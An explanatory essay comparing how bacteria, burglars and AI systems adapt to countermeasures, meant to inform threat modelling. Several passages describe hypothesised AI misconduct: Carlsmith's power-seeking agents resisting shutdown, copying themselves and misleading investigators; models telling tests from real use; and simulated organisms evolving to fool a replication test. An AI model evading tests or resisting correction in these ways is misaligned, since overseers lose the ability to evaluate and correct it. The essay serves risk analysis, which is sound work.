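# Grading how AI threats adapt: what the evolution of biological resistance shows

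## Passive hazards, evolving hazards and planning opponents

A threat model describes what might cause harm, what it can do and how it responds to defences. Engineers write threat models for chemical plants and banks, and companies and governments now write them for artificial intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes threat modelling as finding the weak points of an AI system and anticipating how it could cause harm, through misuse or otherwise.

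The part about responding to defences is difficult to apply to AI. A countermeasure is anything people do to stop or contain a hazard, such as a drug, a vaccine, a lock or a safety test. A hazard's adaptive adversariality is the degree to which it changes in ways that defeat countermeasures. Some hazards don't change at all. People who think about AI risk disagree over whether adaptive adversariality rises by degrees or has a sharp threshold at the point where something begins to plan.

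### A spill, an infection and a burglary

Spilled radioactive material is a passive hazard because its behaviour does not change in response to countermeasures. It can travel a long way and is hard to clean up, but wind and water move it by the same physics whether or not a crew is trying to contain it, and it decays at the same rate under concrete as in the open. If a barrier fails, it is because someone misjudged the ground or the concrete, not because the material adapted.

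Bacteria, by contrast, can evolve to survive an antibiotic. Perron, Inglis and colleagues describe in *Fighting microbial drug resistance* (2015) what happened after London's hospitals began using penicillin. Strains of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections, repeatedly appeared that penicillin could not kill. Most survived because they made an enzyme that disables the drug. In most hospitals these strains quickly outnumbered the susceptible ones, and penicillin stopped being the drug of choice. Biologists call this resistance, a heritable ability to survive a countermeasure that used to work. The corresponding term for immune defences is escape, a change in a pathogen (a disease-causing organism) that stops antibodies or other immune defences from recognising it. A population that gets past countermeasures in these ways, without planning, is an evolving hazard.

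A burglar stopped by a new lock can look for another way in or another target. Allatt (1984), in *Residential Security*, measured how often that happens. In 1980 the local authority fitted locks and bolts to ground-floor doors and windows across an estate of 792 dwellings in Newcastle, England. Over the next year burglary there rose by 9%, compared with 77% on a similar estate nearby without the new locks. Some of the crime moved. Recorded break-ins above the ground floor, where the scheme had fitted nothing, rose from 11 to 17. Other property crimes on the estate, such as car theft, rose from 62 to 120, compared with a rise from 36 to 43 on the other estate. Allatt estimated that the locks had prevented 99 burglaries and shifted about 70 offences to other targets, a net total of 29 offences prevented. When she started the count a month later, with most of the locks in place, that estimate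 rose to more than 120.

In the second year the effect weakened, and Allatt could not establish why. Burglars might have become more astute or more numerous. The locks might also have fallen into disrepair, since some victims reported broken devices that nobody had replaced. Because countermeasures wear out, a rising failure rate does not by itself prove that anything has adapted.

A planning opponent is an agent that models a countermeasure and chooses actions to defeat it. Many of the burglars on such estates barely fit this definition, since earlier research that Allatt cites describes them as likely to be young, inexperienced and opportunist. Safe-breakers fit it better. Ekblom (2015), in *Terrorism*, a chapter on arms races in nature and in crime, describes a long exchange in which criminals used thermic lances and diamond-tipped drills, and safe-makers responded with manganese steel,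 copper layers that carry heat away, and connected alarms. Each side responded to the other's last move and sometimes anticipated the next one.

### Variation, heredity and selection

The bacteria in the London hospitals neither had nor needed such a picture of their opponent, because a population can become resistant to a drug if its members vary, pass on their differences, and those differences affect which members survive.

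Variation in bacteria comes largely from mutations, which are errors in copying DNA when a cell divides. Heredity means that each daughter cell receives a copy of its parent's DNA, errors included. Selection is the difference in survival and reproduction between variants in a particular environment. Suppose that a billion bacteria infect a patient, and that ten of them, or one in a hundred million, happen to carry a mutation that protects them from a certain drug. The drug kills the rest. The ten divide and pass on the mutation, and after 27 doublings there are more than a billion bacteria again, all of them resistant, although no single bacterium has learned anything.

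Biologists took some time to accept this account for microbes. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, describes a period when many microbiologists thought that bacteria acquired useful changes from their surroundings and passed them on. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that mutations protecting the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* against a virus could arise before the bacteria were exposed to it. Exposure then made the existing mutants common. Joshua and Esther Lederberg later demonstrated the same thing more directly.

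How soon a suitable mutant appears depends on population size and mutation rate, whose combined effect Perron and colleagues call the mutation supply rate. Bacteria can also take up genes from one another, even across species, so resistance that evolves in one population can spread to others without evolving again. *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, which causes pneumonia, probably became resistant to penicillin by acquiring DNA from a related species that was already resistant.

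However, Ekblom explains that a lineage evolving by blind variation can rarely pass through a worse design on the way to a better one, because every heritable step has to benefit its carrier or at least do no harm. Since 1988, for example, Lenski's laboratory has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks where the bacteria run out of glucose every day. The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to use it after about 31,000 generations. The other eleven still lacked that ability at 66,000, despite billions of mutations in each, because it required a rearrangement of DNA as well as certain other mutations elsewhere in the genome. An engineer who knew the flask contained citrate would have aimed for it from the start.

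### What "adversarial" runs together

Calling a hazard adversarial can mean that it adapts quickly, that its changes are well aimed, that it prepares in advance, or that it hides. These are separate properties, and natural hazards can have some of them without the others.

Adaptation speed is the time from the first use of a countermeasure to its failure, measured in years or generations. The choice of unit matters because generations vary greatly in length. Lenski's bacteria go through six to seven generations a day, so they reached 66,000 generations in less than thirty years. Humans, at 25 years a generation, would need more than 1.6 million years. A process with no aim can therefore be fast when measured in years. According to Perron and colleagues, resistance to every licensed antibiotic has appeared within a few years of the drug's first clinical use.

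Adaptation can speed up without gaining directedness, the degree to which new variants arise because they are likely to work rather than at random. Half of Lenski's populations evolved unusually high mutation rates and improved slightly faster than the rest, but their directedness didn't change because they produced more mutations of every kind, including harmful ones. CRISPR, a defence system that many bacteria carry, makes genetic changes that match the threat. It stores fragments of an invading virus's DNA in the bacterium's own genome, and those fragments protect the cell and its descendants when the same virus returns. A doctor who treated an infection with bacteria-killing viruses could therefore face directed adaptation, even though bacteria don't plan.

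Some cases fall in between. Ekblom describes how vertebrates have sets of genetic switches that organise the growth of limbs and body segments. A mutation in one of these switches tends to produce a longer or shorter limb that still fits the body, whereas a random change to a complicated structure would usually wreck it. The mutation still occurs regardless of what the animal needs, but its likely results are much more useful.

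CRISPR still adapts to a virus only after encountering it. Foresight means responding to a countermeasure before meeting it. Ekblom regards humans as almost the only species capable of this, because people can model causes and other people's intentions, and can discard a bad plan by imagining how it would go wrong. Luck can look like foresight to an observer. Luria and Delbrück's mutant bacteria resisted a virus they had never encountered, and researchers have found resistance genes in bacteria from permafrost that formed thousands of years ago, long before anyone manufactured antibiotics. A drug's failure on its first use is therefore poor evidence that anything anticipated the drug.

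Even a virus can have concealment, which keeps a defence from detecting the hazard, though it seems the most human of the four. Ekblom recounts how smallpox does this. Cells under attack by the virus release a chemical that alerts their neighbours. At some point in its history, the virus picked up a stretch of human DNA that codes for the receptor for this chemical. Infected cells now make decoy receptors, which soak up the chemical before it reaches other cells. This deception is effective even though nobody planned it. An opponent can also plan without concealing anything, as an army does when it drags cannon up to a castle to break down the walls.

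The four properties are not fully independent. Foresight brings some directedness, because someone who prepares for a lock they have not yet met is choosing methods likely to open it. But directedness, speed and concealment can occur without foresight, which makes it awkward to sort hazards into those with a mind and those without.

### Four answers, and why the choice matters

Where, then, should a threat model place an AI system? There are four answers to test against the evidence:

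- Agency is a difference in kind: Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts nuclear contamination, which is not trying to spread, with AI agents that would try to undermine efforts to stop them, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise treats active resistance as unique to AI among technologies.
- Adaptation is a continuum, on which evolution counts as a slow kind of learning by a whole species, an idea that Ekblom takes from the biologist Geerat Vermeij.
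- Several dimensions vary independently, so that a hazard can rank high on speed and low on foresight, and no single ordering captures both.
- AI failures will mostly resemble accidents: Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, expect this because on long tasks a growing share of models' error comes from inconsistency between attempts, a share they call error-incoherence, and less from consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

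The choice between these answers affects which defences deserve trust, because safety engineering and security engineering rest on opposite assumptions. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) describes safety engineering as dealing with failures, design defects and operating errors, but not with intentional adversaries who adapt. Security engineering assumes such an adversary. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) describes an environment that "actively seeks to invalidate the System's assumptions", so a secure system can follow the best practice of its day and still fail.

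Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, illustrate the difference with a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in a million times. If nobody is trying to trigger it, past records give a fair estimate of how often it will occur, and a company can decide whether that rate is tolerable. An attacker who controls the trigger can produce the fault every time, which makes the estimate useless. Qi and colleagues therefore prefer probabilities for accidents and worst-case analysis for attacks. They acknowledge a grey area, such as when casual users bait a chatbot out of curiosity and get harmful output without intending an attack.

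AI developers already sort risks along these lines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach, which groups risks partly by who the adversary is. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system itself. Mistakes have no adversary, and Shah and colleagues expect standard practices such as testing to work about as well for them as they do for human error. A fourth group, structural risks, covers harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. An evolving hazard would fit best in this group, if it fits anywhere, but the grouping leaves out how such a hazard responds to countermeasures, which is what a defender most needs to know. This omission may matter, because some biologists and AI researchers hold that replication, heredity,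 variation and selection now exist in digital systems. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to turn that claim into measurable thresholds.

Putting a threat in the wrong category causes problems whether we overestimate or underestimate how it adapts. A crash test is informative because a car behaves the same way on the test track as on the road. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A test designed for a passive hazard would miss this difference in behaviour, whatever its cause.

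Assuming that every threat is a determined planner wastes effort, as household burglary shows. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American source of guidance for police, advises that moderate locks should generally suffice, because there is no evidence that more elaborate ones reduce burglary. In *Domestic burglary drop and the security hypothesis*, Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues (2017) examined crime surveys for England and Wales from 1992 to 2011/12 and found strong indications that better household security helped to cause the fall in burglary. The most effective combination was fairly modest, consisting of door and window locks with security lighting. Burglars can plan, and on Allatt's estate some did move to other targets, but a householder who buys enough security to stop a safe-breaker is mostly paying for protection they don't need.

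## Where philosophers and computer scientists draw the line

To decide how much protection is enough, a defender needs a way to tell a planner from something that merely adapts. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, which differ on whether evolving bacteria count as planners.

### Contamination and strategic agents

The case for a sharp line begins with what happens after something goes wrong. In a 2022 talk, Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, contrasted AI agents with nuclear contamination and with a crashed plane. The plane stays where it is, whereas an AI agent whose goals conflicted with ours could copy itself to other computers, mislead the people investigating it, and change its methods when they changed theirs.

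Carlsmith's 2021 report concerns AI systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people.

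A system can do harm without planning or strategic awareness. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. The damage could be serious, but engineers would notice it and could switch the system off. To resist them, the system would need strategic awareness to recognise that it can't supply anyone once it is off, and planning to choose actions that keep it running. Breaking into other computers for extra processing power would also require both.

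Carlsmith expects such power-seeking because power helps with almost any goal, an idea that AI researchers call instrumental convergence. But he treats this as an empirical prediction and accepts that training might produce a grid system that plans well but never considers seeking power. In 2021, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070 at about 5%. A year later, he raised this to more than 10%.

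In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith breaks the argument into smaller conditions. The system must be able to plan, its plans must drive its behaviour, and it must stick to a plan long enough to finish it. It must also consider seizing power as an option. It has to care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful, since a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from stolen computing power. Seizing power also has to look better to the system than behaving. Carlsmith compares this with an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of success. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how much she likes her job, how she feels about lying and how afraid she is of getting caught. Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on planning and motivation, but is less sure about the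 incentives.

Several of these conditions come in degrees, as Carlsmith acknowledges for strategic awareness. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, does plan, but its model of the world covers only the board. Thermostats and forest fires don't plan, and Carlsmith considers it an open question whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, does. But this kind of resistance requires all the conditions together, so a small improvement in the last missing one could turn a system that never resists into one that does.

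Carlsmith grants in a footnote that pathogens are a closer analogy than contamination, but says they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. He also recounts an experiment that makes this gap look smaller. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast a population of simulated organisms replicated. His program measured each new mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. Ofria then randomised the inputs to make the test harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

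Carlsmith presents this as a rudimentary form of the deception he fears from AI, yet none of these organisms had a model of Ofria or a plan. Selection alone can produce good behaviour that lasts only as long as the test. But the organisms needed many rounds of mutation and deletion to evolve that behaviour, while a planner that understood the test might pass it on the first attempt.

### When people supply the planning

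The planning and strategic awareness behind an attack can come from people rather than the machine. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had neither, but the people behind it spent years planning the attack and gathering intelligence on the target. An intelligence agency could use a highly capable AI system in the same way. The system would do the hacking and write the propaganda, while the agency's staff decided when to strike, when to hide and how to respond to a new defence.

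Such a system needs only the first of Carlsmith's three properties. His definition leaves out a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, even though someone else can carry out the plan, because the model isn't choosing its words to advance an objective.

One reply is that the staff and the machine together have all three properties, so the example only moves the agency somewhere else. That is true, but where the agency lies matters to a defender. Laws and access controls can deter people who direct an AI system, and investigators can look for the messages those people have to send to the system and to one another. Each person can also direct only so many systems at once, a limit that wouldn't apply to systems that planned for themselves. But defenders who rated only the machine in their threat model would class it as passive, and would be surprised when the attacks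 changed a week after they introduced a new safeguard.

### Dennett's four kinds of creature

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that all adaptation, from evolution to engineering, rests on a single process of generating options and testing them. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) describes how Dennett arranged the ways of doing this into a tower with four floors. One way to compare the floors is to picture a different creature on each, all faced with poisoned bait.

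Darwinian creatures adapt only by mutation and selection. Most of them eat the poisoned bait and die, and the next generation descends from the few that happened to tolerate it. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also learn by trial and error during their lives, so one that eats a little and falls ill will avoid the bait next time. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can try an action in imagination first, so one that knows what poison does can avoid the bait without tasting it. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use what others have discovered, above all through language, and can learn of the danger by reading the warning on the packet. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, describes humans as both the most intelligent species and the only one with language, and the Gregorian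 level, the highest of the four, connects these two facts.

Each successive kind of creature loses less when a test fails. A Darwinian creature dies, while a Skinnerian creature survives a bad outcome. A Popperian creature tests the option in thought and loses only a moment, and a Gregorian creature relies on tests that others have already done. All four adapt by the same process of trial and error, which supports the view that adaptation is a continuum.

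Failed attacks give a defender much better warning of resistance in an evolving population than of a plan being developed. Bacteria that fail against a drug die where a laboratory can count them, and a clumsy burglar leaves scratches on the lock. An opponent on the third floor, who rejects bad plans in imagination, leaves no such record, so the first attempt that anyone sees may be the one that works.

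Godfrey-Smith asks whether animals form a tower or only a branching tree. He adds a floor between the first two for creatures that learn to predict one event from another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. Researchers have shown this kind of learning in a wide range of animals, including a nematode worm with only 302 neurons. They have reported learning from the consequences of one's own actions in fewer animals, such as bees and crabs, all of which can also learn by prediction. That pattern looks like a tower, but it rests partly on missing reports. Nobody has reported learning from consequences in spiders, for example, but an experiment can miss it by using the wrong stimulus.

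The boundaries between the floors are also unclear. The same nematodes avoid food that has made them sick, but they might be learning from what they did or only associating a taste with feeling ill. Sea anemones that lose a fight become less bold in other situations, and Godfrey-Smith is unsure whether to count that as learning from consequences. He also prefers to treat the categories as nested, so that an animal that learns by trial and error still belongs to an evolving population. Nested categories suit threat models better than a single label, because an opponent can adapt in several ways at once and at different speeds.

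### A causal test for agents

A defender often can't tell whether anything inside an opponent resembles imagination. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that avoids the question. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

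Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it heads left, its chance is 30%. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will head left. It will also head left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, because heading left is then the best way to end up on the right.

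Plenty of things respond to changes around them, as a puddle does when it freezes in the cold, so changing direction isn't quite enough to make the mouse an agent. The experimenter therefore also cuts the link between the mouse's action and its effects, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whichever way it goes. An agent's policy then stops responding to where the cheese is, because its choice no longer makes any difference. A puddle would freeze whether or not its freezing affected anything else.

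Kenton and colleagues argue that this test gives better answers than one based only on whether something's behaviour looks optimal, which the rock would pass. The drawback is that the answer depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary of the system.

### A thermostat, a bacterial population and an AI agent

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. A thermostat that turns on a heater when a room gets cold isn't an agent by itself, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would go on turning that on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding successful actions, in the same way. The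 training process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer changes.

The same test applies to the *Staphylococcus aureus* in London's hospitals. If doctors switched to a drug that the penicillin-disabling enzyme could not disable, a single bacterium that made the enzyme would not change it. Godfrey-Smith points out that even the simplest known bacteria can sense what is outside them, but a bacterium inherits its ways of responding. Over many generations, selection would change the population, but only if protection against the new drug made a difference to survival. The population therefore passes both halves of the test without any planning.

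This result arguably fits the definition. Kenton and colleagues require an agent to be aware of the change, but they allow that the mouse could become aware of it through repeated trials, and selection is a long series of trials. Their mathematical proofs also assume that an agent always finds the best available policy, which is harder to satisfy. Most of Lenski's *E. coli* populations did not, since they never came to use the citrate in their flasks.

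*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition for AI systems but also requires an agent to represent how its actions lead to outcomes. A bacterial population has no such representation, so its evolution would count as agency only under a definition that requires adaptation alone. A defender needs that definition to judge whether a drug will keep working, but needs the stricter one to judge whether the opponent could prepare for a drug it has never encountered.

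A language-model agent is a model trained on text and connected to tools such as a web browser, which it uses over many steps. It has at least four plausible boundaries:

- **The trained model alone.** Its weights, the numbers fixed during training, don't change in use. If its actions start to have different effects and nothing tells it so, it carries on as before, like the thermostat.
- **The model during a task.** It reads the results of its own actions. If an error message reports that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, a capable model will use another command. It can therefore pass the test within seconds without any change to its weights, but it loses what it has learned at the end of the task unless something saves it.
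- **The model and its developer.** The developer can train the next version on records of what failed, so this larger system adapts over weeks or months and keeps its gains.
- **The model and its user.** Someone who meets a refusal can reword the request, and can remember which wording worked.

Choosing the wrong boundary can make an unsafe system look safe. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommendation systems from pushing people towards extreme views, which can make their clicks easier to predict. The system would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than for real clicks. An earlier analysis had concluded that such a system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if engineers built the user model from records of past clicks, people's reactions to recommendations would affect the predictions, and through them the system's policy. The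 system would then adapt to its influence on people through a step missing from the earlier analysis's diagram.

Too much detail can mislead as well. In a common reinforcement learning design, one component chooses actions and another predicts how much reward they will bring. An analyst who treats only the predicting component as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. Treating the two components as one agent avoids this mistake.

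A claim that an AI system does or doesn't adapt is incomplete unless it includes the system's boundary and a time period. For example, "the model's weights are frozen" and "attackers got past the filter within a day" can both be true of the same product.

### What an opponent can see

Even an excellent planner can't respond to a change it doesn't know about. Kenton and colleagues therefore separate changes that happen before an agent settles on its policy from those that happen afterwards, when it is too late to adapt. The theory of online algorithms shows how much this can matter. An online algorithm must make each decision before it knows what will come next, and computer scientists judge it by imagining an adversary who chooses the worst possible series of requests.

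A standard example is paging. A computer keeps some pages of data in a small, fast memory called a cache and the rest in slower storage. When a program requests a page that isn't in the cache, the computer has to fetch it, and an algorithm decides which page to throw out to make room. The algorithm's competitive ratio is the number of fetches it makes over a long series of requests, divided by the fewest fetches possible with hindsight.

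Suppose the cache holds 100 pages and the program uses 101, so one page is always missing. A deterministic algorithm follows fixed rules with no element of chance, so an adversary who knows the rules can work out which page is missing and request it every time. The algorithm then has to load a page on every request. With hindsight, the best plan is to throw out the page whose next request is furthest away, which requires loading at most one page per 100 requests. The ratio of the algorithm's loads to the best plan's is 100, and no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a lower ratio.

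The algorithm can also make random choices that the adversary can't see. It works in rounds, and in each round it keeps every page requested so far and throws out one of the others at random when it needs space. The first request of a round can still be for a page that is certain to be missing, which causes one miss. After that the adversary has to guess. The next new page it requests has a 1 in 100 chance of being missing, the one after that has a 1 in 99 chance, and so on down to 1 in 2, after which a new round starts. The average number of misses in a round is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.19, compared with one for the best plan with hindsight. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994) report in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* that this is the best ratio a randomised algorithm can achieve against such an adversary.

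Ben-David and colleagues compare three adversaries that all know how the algorithm works. The adversaries differ in whether they can see the algorithm's random choices and in how they serve their own requests, which determines the cost in the denominator of the ratio.

| Adversary | What it sees of the algorithm's choices | How it serves its own requests | Ratio with a cache of 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
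| Oblivious | Nothing, because it fixes all its requests in advance | With hindsight | About 5.19 for the best randomised algorithm |
| Adaptive online | Every choice so far | At once, before the algorithm responds | 100 for an algorithm that throws out pages at random |
| Adaptive offline | Every choice so far | With hindsight | At least 100 for any algorithm, and about 519 for one that throws out pages at random |

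Randomness gives no advantage against the adaptive offline adversary. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a deterministic algorithm can match any ratio a randomised algorithm achieves against this adversary. They also proved that the ratio can never exceed the product of the other two ratios, which here is 100 × 5.19, or 519.

The jump from 5.19 to 100 comes from what the adversary can see, not from its skill. The guarantee of 5.19 holds however intelligent the adversary becomes, as long as it can't see the random choices. An adversary that can see into the cache only has to request whatever is missing. A scale that ranked the two by intelligence could easily place the more damaging one lower. Terrorists and burglars benefit in the same way when they can see which buildings have guards.

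The ratio rises gradually instead of jumping if the adversary sees only part of what the algorithm does. Suppose the adversary can look into the cache before one request in ten. It can then force a cache miss on each of those requests, which makes ten misses per 100 requests, compared with at most one for the best plan with hindsight. The ratio is therefore at least 10, about twice the guarantee against an oblivious adversary. A defender who relies on secrecy needs to consider how much information leaks as well as whether any does.

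These guarantees cover the worst case, and real hazards are often less demanding. A bacterial population has no information about which drug a doctor will choose next. Past treatment affects which bacteria survive, so the population does respond to earlier choices, but mutation doesn't reliably produce the most damaging variant. An AI system under test could come much closer to the worst case. If it can't tell test questions from ordinary requests, it has to behave well on all of them or risk exposure, however capable it is. If the questions leak into the training data, a much weaker system could learn to pass them and still misbehave elsewhere.

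## How blind selection defeats a countermeasure: calculation and laboratory tests

A bacterial population with no information about the next drug can still survive it if the population is large enough to already contain a resistant mutant. Simple arithmetic shows roughly how large the population must be, how long the mutant's descendants need to take over, and which countermeasures are hardest for blind selection to defeat.

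### How many resistant variants already exist

Let N be the number of bacteria in an infection and μ the chance that any one of them has a mutation that protects it from a certain drug. The expected number of resistance mutations present before the first dose is N × μ. With a billion bacteria (10⁹) and a chance of one in ten million (10⁻⁷), that is 100.

The chance μ covers every mutation that would work, so it is higher when there are many ways to resist. Perron and colleagues point out that bacteria often become resistant through changes to the drug's target when the gene for that target is large, because a large gene has more places where a useful mutation can occur.

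Resistant bacteria usually outnumber the mutations that produced them, because a mutant that appears early has time to multiply. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, derived formulas for both numbers. If a single cell grows into a billion, the average number of resistant bacteria is N × μ times 20.7, the natural logarithm of a billion. The 100 mutations therefore leave about 2,070 resistant bacteria on average. A few populations with very early mutations pull this average up. Luria and Delbrück's formula for a more typical population gives about 460.

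A doctor can reduce the expected number by adding a second drug with a different target, or by treating the infection while it is small. If resistance to the second drug requires a separate mutation with the same probability, the chance that one bacterium has both mutations is 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻¹⁴.

| Treatment | Bacteria (N) | Chance per bacterium | Expected resistance mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
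| One drug, late | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| Two drugs with independent targets, late | 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| One drug, early | 10⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ |
| Two drugs with independent targets, early | 10⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

When the expected number of resistant bacteria is far below one, it roughly equals the chance that the infection contains any. One drug used against the small infection would meet resistance in about one in 1,000 cases. Vaccines often act early and on several targets at once, which may partly explain why many stay effective longer than drugs.

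The figure for two drugs is a best case. Bacteria with one of the mutations multiply before treatment, and each of their descendants could gain the other, which raises the expected number of bacteria resistant to both drugs in the large infection from 10⁻⁵ to about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The figure also assumes that the doctor gives both drugs together. If the second is given only after the first has failed, the survivors will have grown back to a billion, with about 100 new mutations that make some of them resistant to the second drug. A single change can also defeat both drugs. Perron and colleagues give the example of efflux pumps, which push drugs out of the cell and often work on several antibiotics.

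Blanquart (2019), in *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance*, finds that resistance seems to emerge rarely within patients in many common bacterial species. The first row of the table, taken literally, implies that it should emerge in almost every patient with a large infection. In one study of 51 patients with *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood, whose treatment lasted 26 days on average, resistance to the antibiotic vancomycin increased in only five episodes. Researchers may miss some cases because they seldom take samples both before and after a short treatment. Resistance may also be rare because no single mutation gives enough protection, or because the patient's immune system kills the few survivors. In tuberculosis, where infections last much longer, new resistance within patients is well documented.

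The risk of resistance also depends on the dose, and is highest at an intermediate dose in the models that Blanquart reviews. A very low dose gives mutants little advantage over other bacteria, while a very high one kills the mutants as well.

### How long a variant takes to spread

Suppose that a variant makes up a share p of a population and grows faster than the rest by a fraction s per generation. The ratio of variants to non-variants is p/(1 − p), and it grows exponentially at the rate s. The variant reaches half the population when this ratio reaches one, so the number of generations it needs is

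t = ln[(1 − p)/p] / s

For a variant that starts at one in ten million and has a 10% advantage, this is 16.1/0.1, or about 160 generations. The *E. coli* in Luria and Delbrück's experiments divided every 19 minutes in a rich broth and every 35 minutes in a simpler medium. At half an hour per generation, the variant needs between three and four days, while in an insect that breeds once a year it needs about 160 years.

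The variant is very hard to detect for most of that time. Halfway through, after 80 generations, it makes up only about one in 3,400 of the population. If monitoring first detects it at 1%, about 46 generations remain before it reaches half, which is less than a day for the bacteria and 46 years for the insect.

The formula ignores chance, which can wipe out a variant while only a few copies exist, and it treats the advantage, s, as constant. Many resistance mutations slow growth when the drug is absent, so stopping treatment can make s negative and cause the variant to decline.

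How quickly a countermeasure fails therefore doesn't alone show whether anyone planned its defeat. Here the same process, with the same advantage and no planning, produces both a failure within four days and a countermeasure that lasts for a century. The first may look as if someone studied the countermeasure and found the flaw, and the second may look as if nothing was working against it.

The number of attempts is more informative. If only one random change in ten million works, ten random attempts have about a one-in-a-million chance of including one that works. An opponent that succeeds within ten attempts is probably not guessing at random. But the defender also has to rule out that the opponent already had the solution or copied it, as bacteria do when they take up resistance genes from other species.

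### Rescue, and paths that selection rarely takes

Evolutionary rescue occurs when a population heading for extinction recovers because variants that can survive the new conditions become common. Those variants may exist from the start or appear during the decline, so a drug that works slowly gives the population more chances to produce one.

The small infection of 10,000 bacteria had a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a resistant mutant at the start. If the drug shrinks the population by 90% each generation, the later generations together contain only about 1,100 bacteria, and the chance that one of them is a new resistant mutant is about one in 9,000. If the drug shrinks the population by only 10% each generation, the later generations contain 90,000 bacteria, nine times the starting number, and the chance rises to about one in 110.

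Rescue is much less likely if resistance requires several changes and the early ones are harmful. Suppose resistance takes two mutations in a fixed order, and the first alone slows growth by 10%. Mutation produces carriers of the first change as fast as selection removes them when their share of the population equals the mutation rate divided by the reduction in growth, which is 10⁻⁷/0.1, or one in a million. A population of a billion then has about 1,000 carriers at any time, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per generation of gaining the second mutation. The average wait is 10,000 generations, or about seven months if each generation takes half an hour.

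If the first mutation gave a 10% advantage instead, its carriers would multiply, and the second mutation would probably appear within about 90 generations, or two days. With two harmful steps before the useful one, the wait would be about ten billion generations, or more than 500,000 years even for bacteria.

A larger population can shorten these waits considerably. With a trillion bacteria instead of a billion, the path with one harmful step would take about ten generations. A defender who relies on a harmful intermediate step therefore needs an accurate estimate of the population's size. Such a defence offers little protection against an engineer who knows which changes are needed, because the engineer can make them all at once.

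### The fluctuation test

These calculations assume that resistance mutations occur whether or not the countermeasure is present. Luria and Delbrück tested this assumption with *E. coli* and a virus. The virus might make a few bacteria resistant, or it might kill all but those that were already resistant. Either way, an experimenter sees a few resistant colonies on a plate of dead bacteria.

The two explanations differ in how much the number of survivors should vary between separate cultures. If the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, and the variance of the counts, a measure of their spread, should be about equal to their mean. If mutations occur during earlier growth, the number of survivors depends heavily on when they occur. A mutant that appears with nine doublings to go leaves 512 resistant descendants, while one with two doublings to go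 leaves four. Most cultures should then have few or no survivors, and an occasional one should have a great many.

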